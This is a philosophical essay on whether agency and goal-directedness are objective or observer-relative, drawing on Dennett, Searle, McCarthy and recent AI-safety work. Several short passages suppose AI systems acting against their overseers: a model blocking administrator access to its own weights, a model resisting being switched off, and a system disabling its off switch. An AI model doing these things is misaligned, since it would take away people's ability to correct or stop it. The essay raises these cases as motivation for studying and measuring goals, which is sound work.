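# Are agency and goal-directedness natural abstractions or observer-relative patterns?

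## The question and the ideas needed to ask it

An agent is a system whose goals and information explain what it does. People are the standard example, but philosophers, biologists and AI researchers also call animals, companies and computer programs agents, and they disagree about when the word applies. Some think that calling something an agent states a fact about it, as giving its weight would. Others think the description also depends on the speaker, who finds it useful to describe the thing in terms of goals. They disagree in the same way about *goal-directedness*, the degree to which a system organises its behaviour around bringing about some outcome.

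We naturally say that a mouse that moves towards a piece of cheese on 80 percent of trials has a goal. We say the same of a thermostat, and of a language model running as an agent, which issues commands to a computer, reads the results and carries on until the task is finished. Does saying so state a fact about them, or is it only a useful way to describe them?

The running example below is a mouse from *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024). The mouse starts at the centre of a small grid, with cheese to its left or right with equal probability. It observes where the cheese is, then moves left or right, and gets the cheese if it goes the right way. A mouse that always moves towards the cheese looks plainly goal-directed, and one that picks a direction at random does not. The interesting case is in between, a mouse that moves towards the cheese with probability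 0.8.

Several explanations fit that number. The mouse may want the cheese and misjudge its position on one trial in five, or it may always know where the cheese is and not be hungry on one trial in five. A clockwork toy with a smell sensor wired to its wheels and a steering rod that sometimes sticks would also produce the same number. Even if the mouse does want something, the number doesn't show what it wants. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, ask whether it wants this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. It may have learned to search for something yellow and have no notion of cheese at all. They also ask whether wanting cheese with olives, but never cheese on its own, counts as wanting cheese.

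A thermostat's inner workings, by contrast, are no mystery. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, the AI researcher John McCarthy (1979) credited a simple thermostat with exactly three possible beliefs (the room is too cold, too hot, or OK) and one goal, that the room should be OK. He called ascribing a belief or a want to a machine *legitimate* if it expresses the same information about the machine that it would express about a person, and *useful* if it helps someone understand, predict or repair the machine. By his standards, ascribing beliefs to a thermostat is legitimate but barely useful, since anyone can understand a thermostat without crediting it with beliefs. He expected such ascriptions to be most useful for things whose structure people know very incompletely.

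A large language model fits that description well. Rajcic and Søgaard compare one to the mouse, with a server in place of the grid. The suspected goal is to block administrator access to the model's own weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, instead of to get cheese. Nobody can find a goal by inspecting those numbers, so someone who watches only the model's commands is in much the same position as someone who watches only which way the mouse turns.

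### Some vocabulary, applied to the mouse

A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The mouse's policy is to go towards the cheese with probability 0.8 and away from it with probability 0.2, wherever the cheese is. A policy describes only behaviour, so the mouse and the clockwork toy can have the same one.

A *utility function* assigns numbers to outcomes to represent how strongly a system prefers each. MacDermott and colleagues give the mouse +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. The mouse then scores 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6 on average, while a mouse that always went the right way would score 1 and a random one 0. The scale is arbitrary. Using 10 and 0 would represent the same preference and give the same MEG (maximum entropy goal-directedness, their measure of how much better than chance a utility function predicts a system's choices).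 Assigning these numbers doesn't require assuming that anything in the mouse's brain corresponds to them. A good part of the dispute about agency concerns what, if anything, justifies moving from "this utility function fits the mouse" to "the mouse has these preferences somewhere inside it".

A *latent variable* is a quantity in a model that explains what we observe but that we don't observe directly. For example, an observer who sees the mouse turn towards the cheese, move faster than usual and finish the whole block can explain all three with one latent variable, hunger. On many views, goals are also latent variables.

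An *ontology* is the set of objects and variables a mind uses to describe the world. MacDermott and colleagues model the mouse with only three variables: where the cheese is, which way the mouse moves, and whether it gets the cheese. A physiologist might describe the mouse in terms of muscle fibres and nerve signals. That ontology has no variable for cheese, so the physiologist might predict every step but could not express the statement "it moves towards the cheese".

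A *natural kind*, finally, is a category whose members resemble one another no matter who sorts them, so studying a few teaches something about the rest. Gold is the textbook example. Every gold atom has 79 protons, which is why every sample melts at the same temperature and resists corrosion. "Weed" is not a natural kind, because a weed is just a plant that some gardener doesn't want, and studying some weeds teaches a botanist little about others.

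Agents don't share a chemistry, so if they form a natural kind, they must be alike in how they work. In *Agency in Humans and AI*, Chai and Railton (2025) list seven capacities: representing the environment and oneself, directing resources at goals, forming expectations about the value of each available behaviour, choosing on that basis, planning over time, learning from outcomes that differ from those expected, and doing all this more or less without outside control. In their terms, these capacities make up a "functional kind", because a system that has them can pursue a goal across time and changing circumstances. Each capacity comes in degrees. A sponge larva, which has only a precursor of a nervous system, can swim towards light, avoid threats and find a spot on a reef to settle, and a robot vacuum cleaner can learn the map of a room. Chai and Railton see little reason to deny either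 of them some claim to being an agent. They consider a grain of sand tossed by a current a different sort of thing, even if it happens to trace the same path as the larva.

Their reason is partly what goes on inside the larva and partly that its behaviour is "best explained" as organised around accomplishing a task. A sceptic will want to know for whom that explanation is best.

### Three questions that come apart

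That sceptic is asking one of three questions that are easy to run together:

- The *dependence* question: does the truth of "this is an agent" depend on an observer?
- The *convergence* question: would different observers arrive at the same verdict?
- The *structure* question: is there a distinctive structure inside the things that people call agents?

Whether agency is real, whether observers will agree about it, and whether they can find it by looking inside a system are separate questions. Money is an example of how the answers can differ. In *Social Ontology*, the philosopher John Searle (2006) divides the features of the world into *observer-independent* ones, such as mass and gravitational attraction, and *observer-relative* ones, which exist only because of people's attitudes. His rough test is whether the fact could have obtained if there had never been any conscious agents. The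 paper and ink of a twenty-dollar bill pass this test, but its being worth twenty dollars fails, because a thing is money only if people take it to be money. Yet someone who thinks that the bill in Searle's hand is not a twenty-dollar bill is mistaken. Searle holds that claims about a thing can be objectively true or false even if the thing depends on attitudes for its existence. So observers can agree about money even though it is observer-relative. They would find little structure common to all money, since it has to be easy to recognise and carry and hard to counterfeit, but its physical make-up is otherwise more or less irrelevant.

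Other combinations also occur. *Screwdriver Philosophy* discusses Searle's account of technical objects, including his example of a screwdriver, which counts as one only because people make it, use it or regard it as one. Being a screwdriver is observer-relative too, but it also depends heavily on physical structure, since a banknote can't turn a screw. Searle lists tectonic plates among the things that exist independently of anyone, yet geologists disagreed for decades in the twentieth century about whether continents move. Two engineers can agree about every wire in a thermostat and still disagree about whether it has a goal. If so, a complete answer to the structure question would not by itself determine whether to call the thermostat goal-directed.

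Convergence also depends on who the observers are. The people who agree about the twenty-dollar bill all grew up with money. A visitor who had never used money would see printed paper until someone explained it, and might then agree with everyone else. Most humans call a mouse an agent and don't call a stone one, but they share a biology and a long habit of guessing at one another's intentions, so their agreement is weak evidence about what a very different mind would say.

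Keeping the questions apart helps in evaluating *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026), which rejects accounts on which agency depends on the observer's chosen frame of reference. It argues that agency would then be a property of the perspective rather than an objective feature of the system. The money case suggests that this conclusion may not follow. If agency were like money, no system would have it on its own, but there could still be right and wrong answers about which systems have it. Agency may not be like money, though, because a whole society has settled what counts as a dollar and nobody has settled what counts as a goal.

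Searle would resist the comparison where minds are concerned. He insists that the attitudes that make a piece of paper into money are not observer-relative, since a person who thinks "this is a twenty-dollar bill" thinks it whether or not anyone else notices. He also argues that observer-relative facts need observers, whose own mental states must exist in some more basic way. Anyone who holds that all agency is observer-relative therefore has to explain what the observers are. But Searle does count every *function* as observer-relative, even the heart's function of pumping blood, because a function is a cause that serves a purpose, and someone has to supply the purpose. On that reasoning, the thermostat has the job of keeping the room warm only relative to the people who installed it, while the mouse's hunger, if it is a conscious desire, doesn't depend on an observer. The three opening examples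 can therefore get different answers, and it is not obvious whether the language model is more like the thermostat or the mouse.

### Why AI researchers care

Much of the worry about harm from AI is stated in terms of goals. MacDermott and colleagues give this as their reason for wanting to measure goal-directedness, and they note that some prominent researchers have called for AI systems that are deliberately not agents. One forecast is that a model will resist being switched off because it can't finish its task once it is off. This is an inference from the model's goal to its behavior in a situation that perhaps nobody has yet observed. The inference has some basis if the goal is a fact about the model, but it is less clear what justifies it if "it has this goal" only summarizes how the model has behaved so far. People also have to rely on such inferences more as they delegate more. In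 Chai and Railton's example, the passenger in a driverless taxi names the destination and leaves every intermediate decision to the car.

Instructions raise a different problem. If a developer tells a system never to harm people, the system will apply the instruction to whatever it classifies as a person. "Person" is a narrower category than "agent" (a mouse may be an agent, though hardly anyone would call it a person), but the two are related because people usually think of a person as someone with aims and a view of the world. If the system's category excludes patients in a coma or includes limited companies, it can follow the instruction exactly and still do something the developer would have forbidden. The convergence question matters most here, because the developer needs the system to draw the line where people draw it, but doesn't need to know whether the line exists independently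 of everyone.

The positions differ over which of the three questions they put first. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) holds that a system really has beliefs and desires if the *intentional stance*, the strategy of treating it as a rational agent, reliably predicts what it does. He also holds that whether the strategy succeeds is an objective matter. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that whether a system counts as an agent depends on a *reference frame*, the boundary, variables and standards that an observer fixes before judging. Realists take agency to be a structure in the world. Some appeal to *coherence theorems*, on which a system whose preferences meet certain consistency conditions acts as if it were maximising expected utility, while a system that violates them can be led into sure losses. Others appeal to *selection theorems*, which show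 that anything performing well enough on a wide enough range of tasks must carry certain information or structure inside it. McCarthy guessed something close to this when he wrote that a Martian or a machine would need structures similar to ours to solve similar problems. Defenders of *natural abstractions* hold that a wide range of minds would arrive at the same concept of an agent because of how the world is structured. They try to make this idea precise with *natural latents*, a special class of latent variables.

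## Dennett's view that goals are real patterns

The philosopher Daniel Dennett first set out the intentional stance in 1971, defended a bolder version in 1981, and collected his essays on it in *The Intentional Stance* (1987). In 1991 he added that people who take the stance toward a system find a pattern in its behaviour, and that this pattern is real even though seeing it takes a particular way of looking.

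### Three ways to predict a chess computer

In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) imagines someone playing chess against a computer and trying to predict its next move. The player could use any of three strategies, which Dennett calls stances.

The *physical stance* relies on the machine's physical state and the laws of nature. The player would trace the energy of each keystroke through the circuits until the machine printed its reply. This would work in principle, but nobody could do it in practice. People mostly use the physical stance for breakdowns ("it won't move, because it isn't plugged in").

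A player who takes the *design stance* ignores the hardware and predicts the machine's move by reading the program and following its instructions. This assumes that the machine works as its makers intended, so the prediction fails if the machine breaks. People similarly predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery.

The *intentional stance* ignores the program too. The player supposes that the computer wants to win, knows the rules and has information about where the pieces are, then works out the best move and predicts that the computer will make it. This assumes that the program is good, so it fails wherever the program has a weakness. Even so, it was the player's best hope against the top machines of 1971, which had become too complex for their own designers to predict from the design stance. The player often can't identify a single move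 this way, but can narrow the legal moves in a typical position to the roughly half a dozen worth considering.

In *True Believers*, Dennett turns this into a general recipe. The predictor treats the thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want, and predicts that it will act to get what it wants in light of what it believes. The predictor assumes from the start that the thing is rational and uses that assumption to work out its beliefs. A mouse that can see a cat at one hole and cheese at another will go for the cheese, and anyone can predict this without knowing anything about the mouse's brain.

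### When a predictable system is a believer

In 1971 Dennett avoided saying that the chess computer really has beliefs. He called it an intentional system only relative to a person who uses this strategy to make sense of its behaviour. By 1981 he had dropped this caution. He held that to be a believer in the fullest sense is just to be a system whose behaviour the intentional strategy predicts reliably and in quantity. On this view, having a particular belief means that the most predictive interpretation of the system includes that belief.

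Dennett argues for this step by saying that nobody has a better test. He expected that any attempt to separate the systems that really have beliefs from those that people merely find it handy to treat that way would either go on forever or end with someone stipulating an answer. People can, however, check whether the strategy of treating a system as if it had beliefs works. It works very well for people, less well for clams, and a little even for lightning, which an electrician once told him always "wants" to find the best way to ground.

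Dennett considers the objection that his view seems to attribute beliefs and desires to everything, even the lectern in his lecture room. Someone could describe the lectern as believing that it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wanting above all to stay there, and this description correctly predicts that it will not move. He answers that everyone knew this already and chose the beliefs and desires to fit, so the intentional stance added no predictive power. With people, animals and chess computers, the stance gives predictions that nobody can get in any other practical way.

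That answer seems to make a system's beliefs depend on who is observing it. An engineer who understands a thermostat doesn't need the intentional stance to predict it, and a clever enough engineer wouldn't need it for a chess computer either. The computer might then be a believer for most of us but not for the engineer, a result Dennett calls intolerable. He says people are free to adopt the stance or not, but how well it would work if they did is an objective fact.

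He also thinks this behavioural test indirectly constrains what is inside a system. Someone could take a simple thermostat off the boiler and use it to control the water level in a tank, so its internal state is hardly *about* heat. Suppose an engineer gives it an eye that can spot shivering people, some knowledge of geography, and the ability to buy its own fuel. With each addition, the device could do fewer other jobs without internal changes, and it becomes more reasonable to say that its states are about the temperature of the particular room it heats. Dennett thinks there is no point in this process at which real belief begins.

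### What makes a pattern real

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, explains what the predictor has found, starting with something much simpler than a mind. He prints six pictures, which he calls frames, each with ten rows of ninety dots. The program that made them alternates ten black dots with ten white ones along each row, starting with black. This produces five black squares separated by white gaps, a pattern he calls *bar code*. Random noise then distorts the frames, some much more than others. The squares are obvious in the cleanest frame, while the noisiest looks like pure speckle.

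Suppose someone wants to send one of these frames to a friend. They could send a *bit map*, which lists the colour of every dot in order. This takes 900 bits and works for any picture. Or they could send "ten black, ten white, repeating, except for the following dots" and list the exceptions. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin defined a series as random if no description of it is shorter than the series itself. Following him, Dennett says that a pattern exists in some data if there is a description of the data more efficient than the bit map, "whether or not anyone can concoct it".

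Dennett gives no figures for the savings, but we can calculate them using information theory. If noise flips each dot with probability p, the best possible code for the exceptions needs on average 900 × H(p) bits, where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). A cruder code would list the position of each flipped dot, using 10 bits per position.

| Dots flipped | Cost of exceptions, best code | Cost of exceptions, crude code |
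|---|---|---|
| 1% (9 dots) | 73 bits | 90 bits |
| 10% (90 dots) | 422 bits | 900 bits |
| 25% (225 dots) | 730 bits | 2,250 bits |
| 50% (450 dots) | 900 bits | 4,500 bits |

The sender also needs a few bits to state the bar code. At 25 percent noise, the level in two of Dennett's frames, the pattern still saves about 170 bits. At 50 percent it saves nothing, because knowing the bar code no longer helps to guess the colour of any dot. At that level the pattern is gone, even though the same program printed the picture. The crude code shows why Dennett adds "whether or not anyone can concoct it". Someone who knew only that code would find no saving at 10 percent noise and might wrongly conclude that there was no pattern.

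The same arithmetic applies to the mouse that moves towards the cheese on 80 percent of trials. Someone who knows where the cheese was each time can record 100 trials in about 72 bits instead of 100. This is a pattern with 20 percent noise, and some formal measures of goal-directedness build on a similar idea. But we can say "it turns towards the cheese" without assuming that the mouse wants anything, and the same description fits the clockwork toy equally well. The intentional stance is justified only if it makes further predictions, such as what the mouse will do if someone blocks its usual path.

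Dennett extends his argument from patterns of dots to minds using the Game of Life, a grid of cells devised by the mathematician John Conway. Each cell is either on or off and has eight neighbours. If exactly three neighbours are on, the cell is on at the next step. If exactly two are on, it stays as it is. Otherwise it is off. This rule is the grid's entire physics and nothing is hidden, so anyone who applies it can predict the grid's future perfectly.

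Yet people who watch the grid soon start talking about larger things. A *glider* is a group of five cells that crawls diagonally across the grid, changing shape as it goes. An *eater* is a group that can destroy a glider in four steps. No cell ever moves, so gliders exist only at this higher level of description. Predictions at that level are quick but risky, since stray debris can break a glider.

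Enthusiasts have shown that gliders and eaters could in principle form a working computer. One estimate for a version that also copies itself is about 10 trillion cells. Such a computer could play chess. Someone who had no idea what it was would have to work through trillions of cells for hundreds of thousands of steps to predict it, whereas someone who guessed that it was playing chess could look for White's best move. Dennett thinks that we save about as much work when we predict that a person will duck if someone throws a brick at them.

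### The Martians who need only physics

The philosopher Robert Nozick suggested testing this view by imagining Martians so intelligent that we are to them as thermostats are to engineers. They predict everything we do from the motions of particles, without thinking of us as having beliefs or goals. If we are not believers from their point of view, then whether we are believers seems to depend on who is observing us.

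Dennett replies that the Martians would be missing something perfectly objective. Suppose they watch a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors, and they predict the exact movements of his fingers on the telephone and the exact vibrations of his vocal cords. If they don't see that he and countless other people could have placed the order in countless other ways, with almost the same effect on the market, they have missed a real pattern.

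He also imagines a human and a Martian competing to predict what will happen after Mrs Gardner answers the telephone. They hear her ask whether her caller is bringing the boss to dinner and could pick up some wine. The human predicts that within an hour a car will arrive with two people and a bottle. The Martian makes the same prediction, but only after calculating every turn of the journey, including how the car brakes to avoid a collision five miles away. To the Martian, the human's success looks like magic. An audience member in Oxford objected that a Martian who included the human in its calculations would have foreseen the human's prediction too. Dennett agreed, but said the Martian would still be baffled that a lump of machinery with so little information could produce a true sentence about the car.

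A Martian that also calculated the alternatives could still overlook what they have in common. It could change the broker's finger movements, run the physics again and see the same effect on the market, and it could do this a million times. But to state the result in any form shorter than a million separate cases, it would have to say that each case is an order for 500 shares. If it never says this, it has missed a truth about its own calculations.

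On the 1991 definition, a pattern exists if some description of the data is shorter than the bit map, even for a predictor that has no need of compression. Whether such a description exists is a mathematical matter, so it doesn't depend on whether a Martian has room in its memory for the whole bit map. Conway's Game of Life is a better example, because everyone who knows its rule can already predict that world perfectly, and the gliders are still there. The length of a description does depend on the language it is in, though. Changing from one general-purpose programming language to another alters the shortest length by no more than a fixed amount, which hardly matters for a long record of behaviour but could matter for a short one.

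But the definition gives the Martians no reason to care about the pattern of human beliefs and desires. Compression is valuable to creatures with limited time and memory. To a being without those limits, the pattern is one regularity among an enormous number. Dennett's argument therefore supports the claim that the Martians miss something real, but it gives weaker support to the claim that they miss something important, unless we specify who it is important to.

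Dennett's second argument is that other intelligent beings would share our concept of beliefs and goals. He says Martians who observe, theorise and communicate must treat themselves and one another as having beliefs and goals, so they can't lack the concept and can only fail to apply it to us. This is plausible, but partly a matter of definition. He answers the suggestion that some intelligent beings might have no use for predicting or communicating by saying he can't see why we would call them intelligent. Even if Martians had the concept, they might apply it to different things than we do.

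### Two interpreters of one person

Even if patterns are there for anyone to find, two people may find different ones. Dennett imagines Jones and Brown betting on the next dot in a noisy series. Jones bets on the plain bar code and allows for plenty of errors. Brown has noticed some order in what Jones treats as noise, so his pattern is more complicated, but he is wrong only 5 percent of the time. Brown says his pattern is more real. Jones replies that his own is much easier to use and makes him just as much money.

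Description length can settle some disputes like this. Suppose Jones's pattern has 25 percent noise on a 900-dot frame. Listing his exceptions then takes 730 bits and listing Brown's takes about 258, so Brown has the shorter description overall unless his pattern takes over 470 bits more to state than Jones's. But Jones claimed only to have an easy description that makes money, not the shortest one.

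Dennett then replaces the dots with a person called Ella. Brown and Jones each interpret her beliefs and desires. Their interpretations are broadly similar and predict her behavior about equally well over the long run, but they differ in places. In one drastic case, Brown predicts that Ella will decide to kill herself, and Jones disagrees.

If she does, Dennett says, that doesn't necessarily mean Brown was right about her all along. Jones can count this as one of the errors he expected, just as Brown did when he wrongly predicted whether Ella would order the steak or the lobster. A close enough look at her in the final moments would have favoured Brown's prediction, but it would have meant leaving the intentional stance for the design or physical stance, and both men had agreed to treat such details as noise. Each may keep winning some of these disagreements, with no pattern in the wins that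 either could use to improve his predictions.

Dennett concludes that one person could have two different and equally real patterns, with no deeper fact to settle which describes her real beliefs. "The choice of a pattern would indeed be up to the observer", he writes. This goes further than the philosopher Donald Davidson, who compared rival interpretations to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales. Those scales express the same temperature in different units, but Brown and Jones, who interpret Ella differently, make different predictions about what she will do.

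Despite this concession, Dennett holds that some interpretations are just wrong, which shows when their defenders add ever more far-fetched excuses (she didn't believe the gun was loaded, because she took the bullets for chocolates wrapped in foil). In 1981 he also thought that the problem of rival interpretations was negligible in practice for human beings. He borrowed McCarthy's comparison of interpretation to code-breaking, where the longer the coded message, the smaller the chance that two unrelated solutions both fit. Neither essay gives a real example of a person with two equally good and seriously different interpretations.

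The comparison is less reassuring for a system with a short track record, such as a newly trained AI model. Two accounts of its goals might fit everything it has done so far and differ only over a rare case that matters a great deal. The intentional stance may also stop working in situations unlike any yet observed.

### Usefulness without truth?

*Instrumentalism* is the view that a way of talking can be a useful tool without being true. Critics have often read Dennett as an instrumentalist, and his wording in 1971 gave them reason to. Stich notes in *Connectionism, Realism, and realism* that Dennett had used the label himself and later called doing so "a tactical error".

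The philosophers Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore supported the charge with an argument from evolution. They reasoned that if creatures don't, strictly speaking, have beliefs, then beliefs can't have helped them survive. In *Back from the Drawing Board*, Dennett (1993) replies with the example of a sailboat. Its centre of gravity is a mathematical point, not a part of the boat, but a low one helps keep the boat from capsizing, and nobody concludes that boats don't really have centres of gravity.

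Dennett thinks that centres of gravity are worth taking seriously because they help to represent real forces, and that beliefs and goals are worth taking seriously for a similar reason. A precise definition would not be enough. In *Real Patterns*, he defines his "lost sock centre" as the centre of the smallest sphere that would contain all the socks he has ever lost. It is as precise as a centre of gravity but of no use to anyone.

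Dennett argues that these patterns can have effects, using the example of a "Free Lunch" sign placed in a restaurant window, first in New York and then in Tokyo. The sign would draw a bigger crowd in New York, where more people can read it, and its meaning would affect the crowd more than the colour of its lettering would. An experimenter could confirm this by changing one thing at a time, which is how people usually establish causes. Dennett also appeals to results in answering Richard Rorty, who, as Dennett reads him, might say that people who talk about beliefs only encourage one another to think that such talk works. Dennett replies that astrologers encourage one another too, but that nobody has got rich by betting on the patterns astrologers see, though some have by selling them.

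Fodor held the stronger view that beliefs are real only if the pattern visible in behaviour matches a pattern of structures in the brain, something like sentences in a language of thought. Dennett answers with more dot pictures. A program scatters black dots loosely around five centres, and a simple filter then sharpens the picture by repeatedly giving small groups of neighbouring dots the colour of their majority. The result looks much like a noisy bar code, although it was not made by adding noise to a clean one. He suggests that natural selection could similarly produce behaviour that looks orderly and rational without the brain containing explicit rules for it, just as birds' wings conform to the principles of aerodynamics without containing them.

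This shows that a real pattern in behaviour doesn't require a matching pattern inside. It doesn't explain how the brain produces the behaviour. Engel (1995), in *Le patternalisme de Dennett*, objects that Dennett systematically avoids discussing the exact relation between the intentional level and the physical ones, and finds the notion of a pattern too weak to support our sense that minds are real. The complaint is fair with regard to mechanism, and Dennett himself wrote in 1981 that we just don't know how the machinery works. But it counts against the reality of goals only if, like Fodor, one thinks the mechanism has to resemble the description. Dennett ends *Real Patterns* by declining to say whether his view is instrumentalism or realism, because he finds the view clearer than either label.

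### Are patterns too cheap?

Another objection is that Dennett's test counts too many patterns as real. McAllister (2026), in *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?*, points out that any data set is the sum of any pattern you like and a remainder. Scientists routinely find several patterns in the same data. In sea-level measurements, for example, oceanographers see a bulge at the equator caused by the Earth's rotation, broad hills and valleys caused by uneven gravity, and small local differences caused by tides and currents. McAllister finds no objective way to separate such patterns from bogus ones, and concludes that if any pattern is real, all of them are.

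He rejects successful prediction as a test because a pattern that does worse on new data is still in the data, only with more noise, and any limit on noise would be arbitrary. The bar-code frames suggest that a limit need not be arbitrary, since their 50 percent limit is the point at which the pattern stops saving any bits. Most patterns that someone could subtract from a frame would also save no bits, so Dennett's test excludes them.

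McAllister's case against compression is harder to dismiss. The same cause can produce the same pattern in two experiments, but the second can be so much noisier that a bogus pattern compresses its data better. Dennett's noisiest frame is an example, because the program that printed the bars is still at work but the bars have disappeared. Dennett accepts this result because he regards an "indiscernible pattern" as close to a contradiction, but McAllister can't accept it because he wants patterns to be evidence of causes. They disagree about what makes a pattern real, and an investigator who wants to know what is happening inside a system has reason to side with McAllister.

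The test is also too loose for identifying goals, because the path of a falling stone is highly compressible and the stone has no goal. In 2007, the philosophers of science Ladyman and Ross proposed a stricter definition, which McAllister quotes. A real pattern must support predictions beyond the data in which it was found, and it must be a more economical encoding than the bit map. There must also be no other real pattern that takes less computation and from which a physically possible device could make the same predictions. Ladyman and Ross measure computation by *logical depth*, roughly the time a computer needs to produce the data from a short program. McAllister, citing work by Suñé and Martínez, links the condition about computation to the idea that a real pattern must be *indispensable* for prediction.

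Under the stricter definition, the lectern and the stone have no real desires, because simple mechanics predicts their behavior with less work than attributing desires to them would take. The definition may also rule out the Martians as competitors, since a device that tracked every particle on Wall Street is probably not physically possible. But it makes the reality of goals depend on what other patterns exist. The philosopher Paul Churchland expected neuroscience to discover a better pattern than beliefs and desires. If that pattern were also easier to compute, beliefs would fail the indispensability condition, whereas for Dennett both patterns would be real. McAllister objects that the condition allows only one real pattern in each set of data, and that Ladyman and Ross give no reason to think the world is like that. The example of sea level suggests that one set of data can contain several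 real patterns.

John Haugeland, in *Pattern and Being*, looked for the missing restriction in standards instead of computation. On his account, a pattern counts as an object only if the people who recognise it hold it to standards that it could fail to meet. A chess player who sees a "rook" move diagonally has to conclude that it isn't a rook or that the move is illegal. For beliefs and desires, the standard is rationality. This explains how an interpreter can be wrong. But Haugeland thought such standards are ultimately social, so nothing exists as an object for an animal without social norms. Dennett found this startling and replied that social standards could only have developed among creatures that natural selection had already built to avoid errors. If Haugeland is right, the mouse doesn't have beliefs about the cheese in the way a person does, however well the intentional stance predicts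 its behaviour.

More recent work addresses how to choose among the many patterns that data contain. Gładziejewski (2025), in *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction*, uses a rule from statistics, which is to choose the pattern whose length plus the length of its exceptions is smallest. He applies it to the string 0110111001101110. Repeating "01" eight times takes 2 bits plus 10 for errors, repeating "01101111" twice takes 8 plus 2, and copying out the string takes 16, so the rule selects the second, with a total of 10. But the string is exactly "01101110" twice, which needs only 8 bits. Dennett's definition allows for a better pattern like this one, which exists even though it was not among the candidates.

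Gładziejewski regards how far a pattern compresses the data as a mathematical fact. But he adds that the shortest description isn't always best for a particular user, who must also consider how much detail it loses, how accurately it predicts and how much work it takes. Hallgren (2026), in *A Taxonomy of Agents From The Intentional Stance*, treats attributions of agency as choices of this kind. When a slime mould finds the shortest way through a maze, a control theorist may see feedback loops, while a developmental biologist may see a goal. Hallgren thinks each description is good for some predictions and poor for others.

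## The view that agency depends on the observer's choices

On Dennett's view, the observer has a choice only when two interpretations of a person predict her equally well, as Brown's and Jones's did for Ella. Others think the observer decides much more, including where the system ends, which of its features matter and what counts as a goal. Searle agrees with them about machines but not about people.

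### Searle on thermostats and people

Searle calls features that don't depend on an observer *intrinsic*. In a simple thermostat, a metal strip bends as the room cools and closes a circuit, and it would do so even if nobody wanted a warm room. In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, Searle points out that people define thermostats and carburettors by their physical effects, which is why nobody claims to be able to make a carburettor out of pigeons. But the goal of keeping the room at 20 degrees is not intrinsic to the thermostat, which only behaves *as if* it wanted this.

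Searle exempts minds because he thinks that thoughts and desires have their content intrinsically, whereas the symbols in a computer have meaning only because people give it to them. He supports this with his Chinese Room argument, in which someone who knows no Chinese follows a program's rules for handling Chinese characters and gives all the right answers without understanding a word. Searle argues that if running the program doesn't give the person any understanding, it doesn't give a computer any either.

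In 2014 Searle applied this distinction to AI in a review of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"* (Hibbard, 2014) quotes him as saying that superintelligent computers would have "no intelligence, no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency", so there is no real danger of their rising up and killing us. Searle accepted that behaviour is all that matters when a computer flies a plane or plays chess, but he thought we should fear a malicious motive only if it is real.

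The Machine Intelligence Research Institute replied in *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015) that Searle's review scarcely engages with Bostrom's ideas, which seems right. A chess program can beat people without an intrinsic desire to win. Similarly, if we treat a system as having a goal and correctly predict that it will disable its off switch, people will lose the use of the switch whether the goal is intrinsic or only "as if".

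### Can a wall run a word processor?

Searle's view of machines also rests on an argument about computation. Alan Turing defined a computer as something that reads and writes 0s and 1s. A laptop contains voltages, not numerals, and engineers decide that, say, 4 volts counts as a 1 and 7 volts as a 0. The philosopher Ned Block pointed out that an arrangement of cats, mice and cheese could do the same job. Searle infers that if anything we can treat as 0s and 1s will do, then the wall behind him is running WordStar, a word processor, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules matches the structure of the program. He adds that a big enough wall would be running every program, including any that the brain runs.

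For example, suppose a program only has to alternate between two states, A and B. In four seconds, the wall goes through four physical states, w1, w2, w3 and w4. If we let A stand for "w1 or w3" and B for "w2 or w4", the wall has gone through A, B, A, B, as the program requires. We could do this for a sequence of any length, because we decide what the symbols stand for after seeing what the wall did.

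The philosopher David Chalmers replied, in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996), that an object implements a program only if it would also have followed the program in other circumstances. If someone presses K and a word processor displays a "k", it must also be true that it would have displayed a "j" if they had pressed J. Our reading of the wall covers only what happened and gives no reason to expect the wall to follow the program in other circumstances. Chalmers saw that this condition alone is too weak, because anything with a reliable internal clock and a dial can satisfy it for any program that takes no input. He therefore also required the separate parts of the program's state to correspond to separate parts of the object, which must affect one another as the program specifies. Hardly any object meets this condition for a program as complicated as a word processor.

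Searle had already conceded that a tighter definition of computation, one that required causal relations between the program's states, would probably exclude the wall. He didn't think this helped because, in his view, a physical state is a symbol only relative to someone who treats it as one. Preston notes that Searle considered this argument more fundamental than the one about the wall. Searle was less firm in an exchange in The New York Review of Books, where he allowed that someone might still give a clear meaning to the question of whether brains are intrinsically computers.

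Searle's argument about symbols seems to me to prove less than he wanted, because the observer's role is so limited. Someone has to propose that 4 volts counts as a 1, but whether the laptop runs WordStar under that proposal depends entirely on the laptop. "This is running WordStar" is therefore incomplete until the proposal is specified, and then it is plainly true or false.

### Four choices behind one verdict

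Abel and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, apply this kind of reasoning to agency itself. They start from a definition proposed in 2009 by the philosopher Xabier Barandiaran and colleagues, under which an agent must be an individual distinct from its surroundings, be the source of its own actions, have goals or norms, and adapt what it does in pursuit of them. Abel and colleagues argue that checking any of these four conditions requires first making a choice.

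An observer has to choose a boundary to check *individuality*. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick, which we can count as part of the person or part of the surroundings, depending on what the person is doing with it. Similarly, if a learning program uses a neural network, an observer can put the whole network inside the agent, or only its last few layers. This choice can change technical quantities such as the agent's optimal policy.

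Whether something is the *source of its action* depends on which variables the observer includes. A bird seems to be the source of its wingbeats, whereas a wall hit by a wrecking ball is not the source of its fall. The answer is less clear for a thermostat. In a model that contains only the thermostat's switch and the boiler, the switch starts the heating. If the model also includes the room's temperature and the person who set the dial, the switch looks more like one link in a causal chain. Abel and colleagues cite Kenton and others (2023), who state that their results on finding agents in causal models are relative to the choice of variables.

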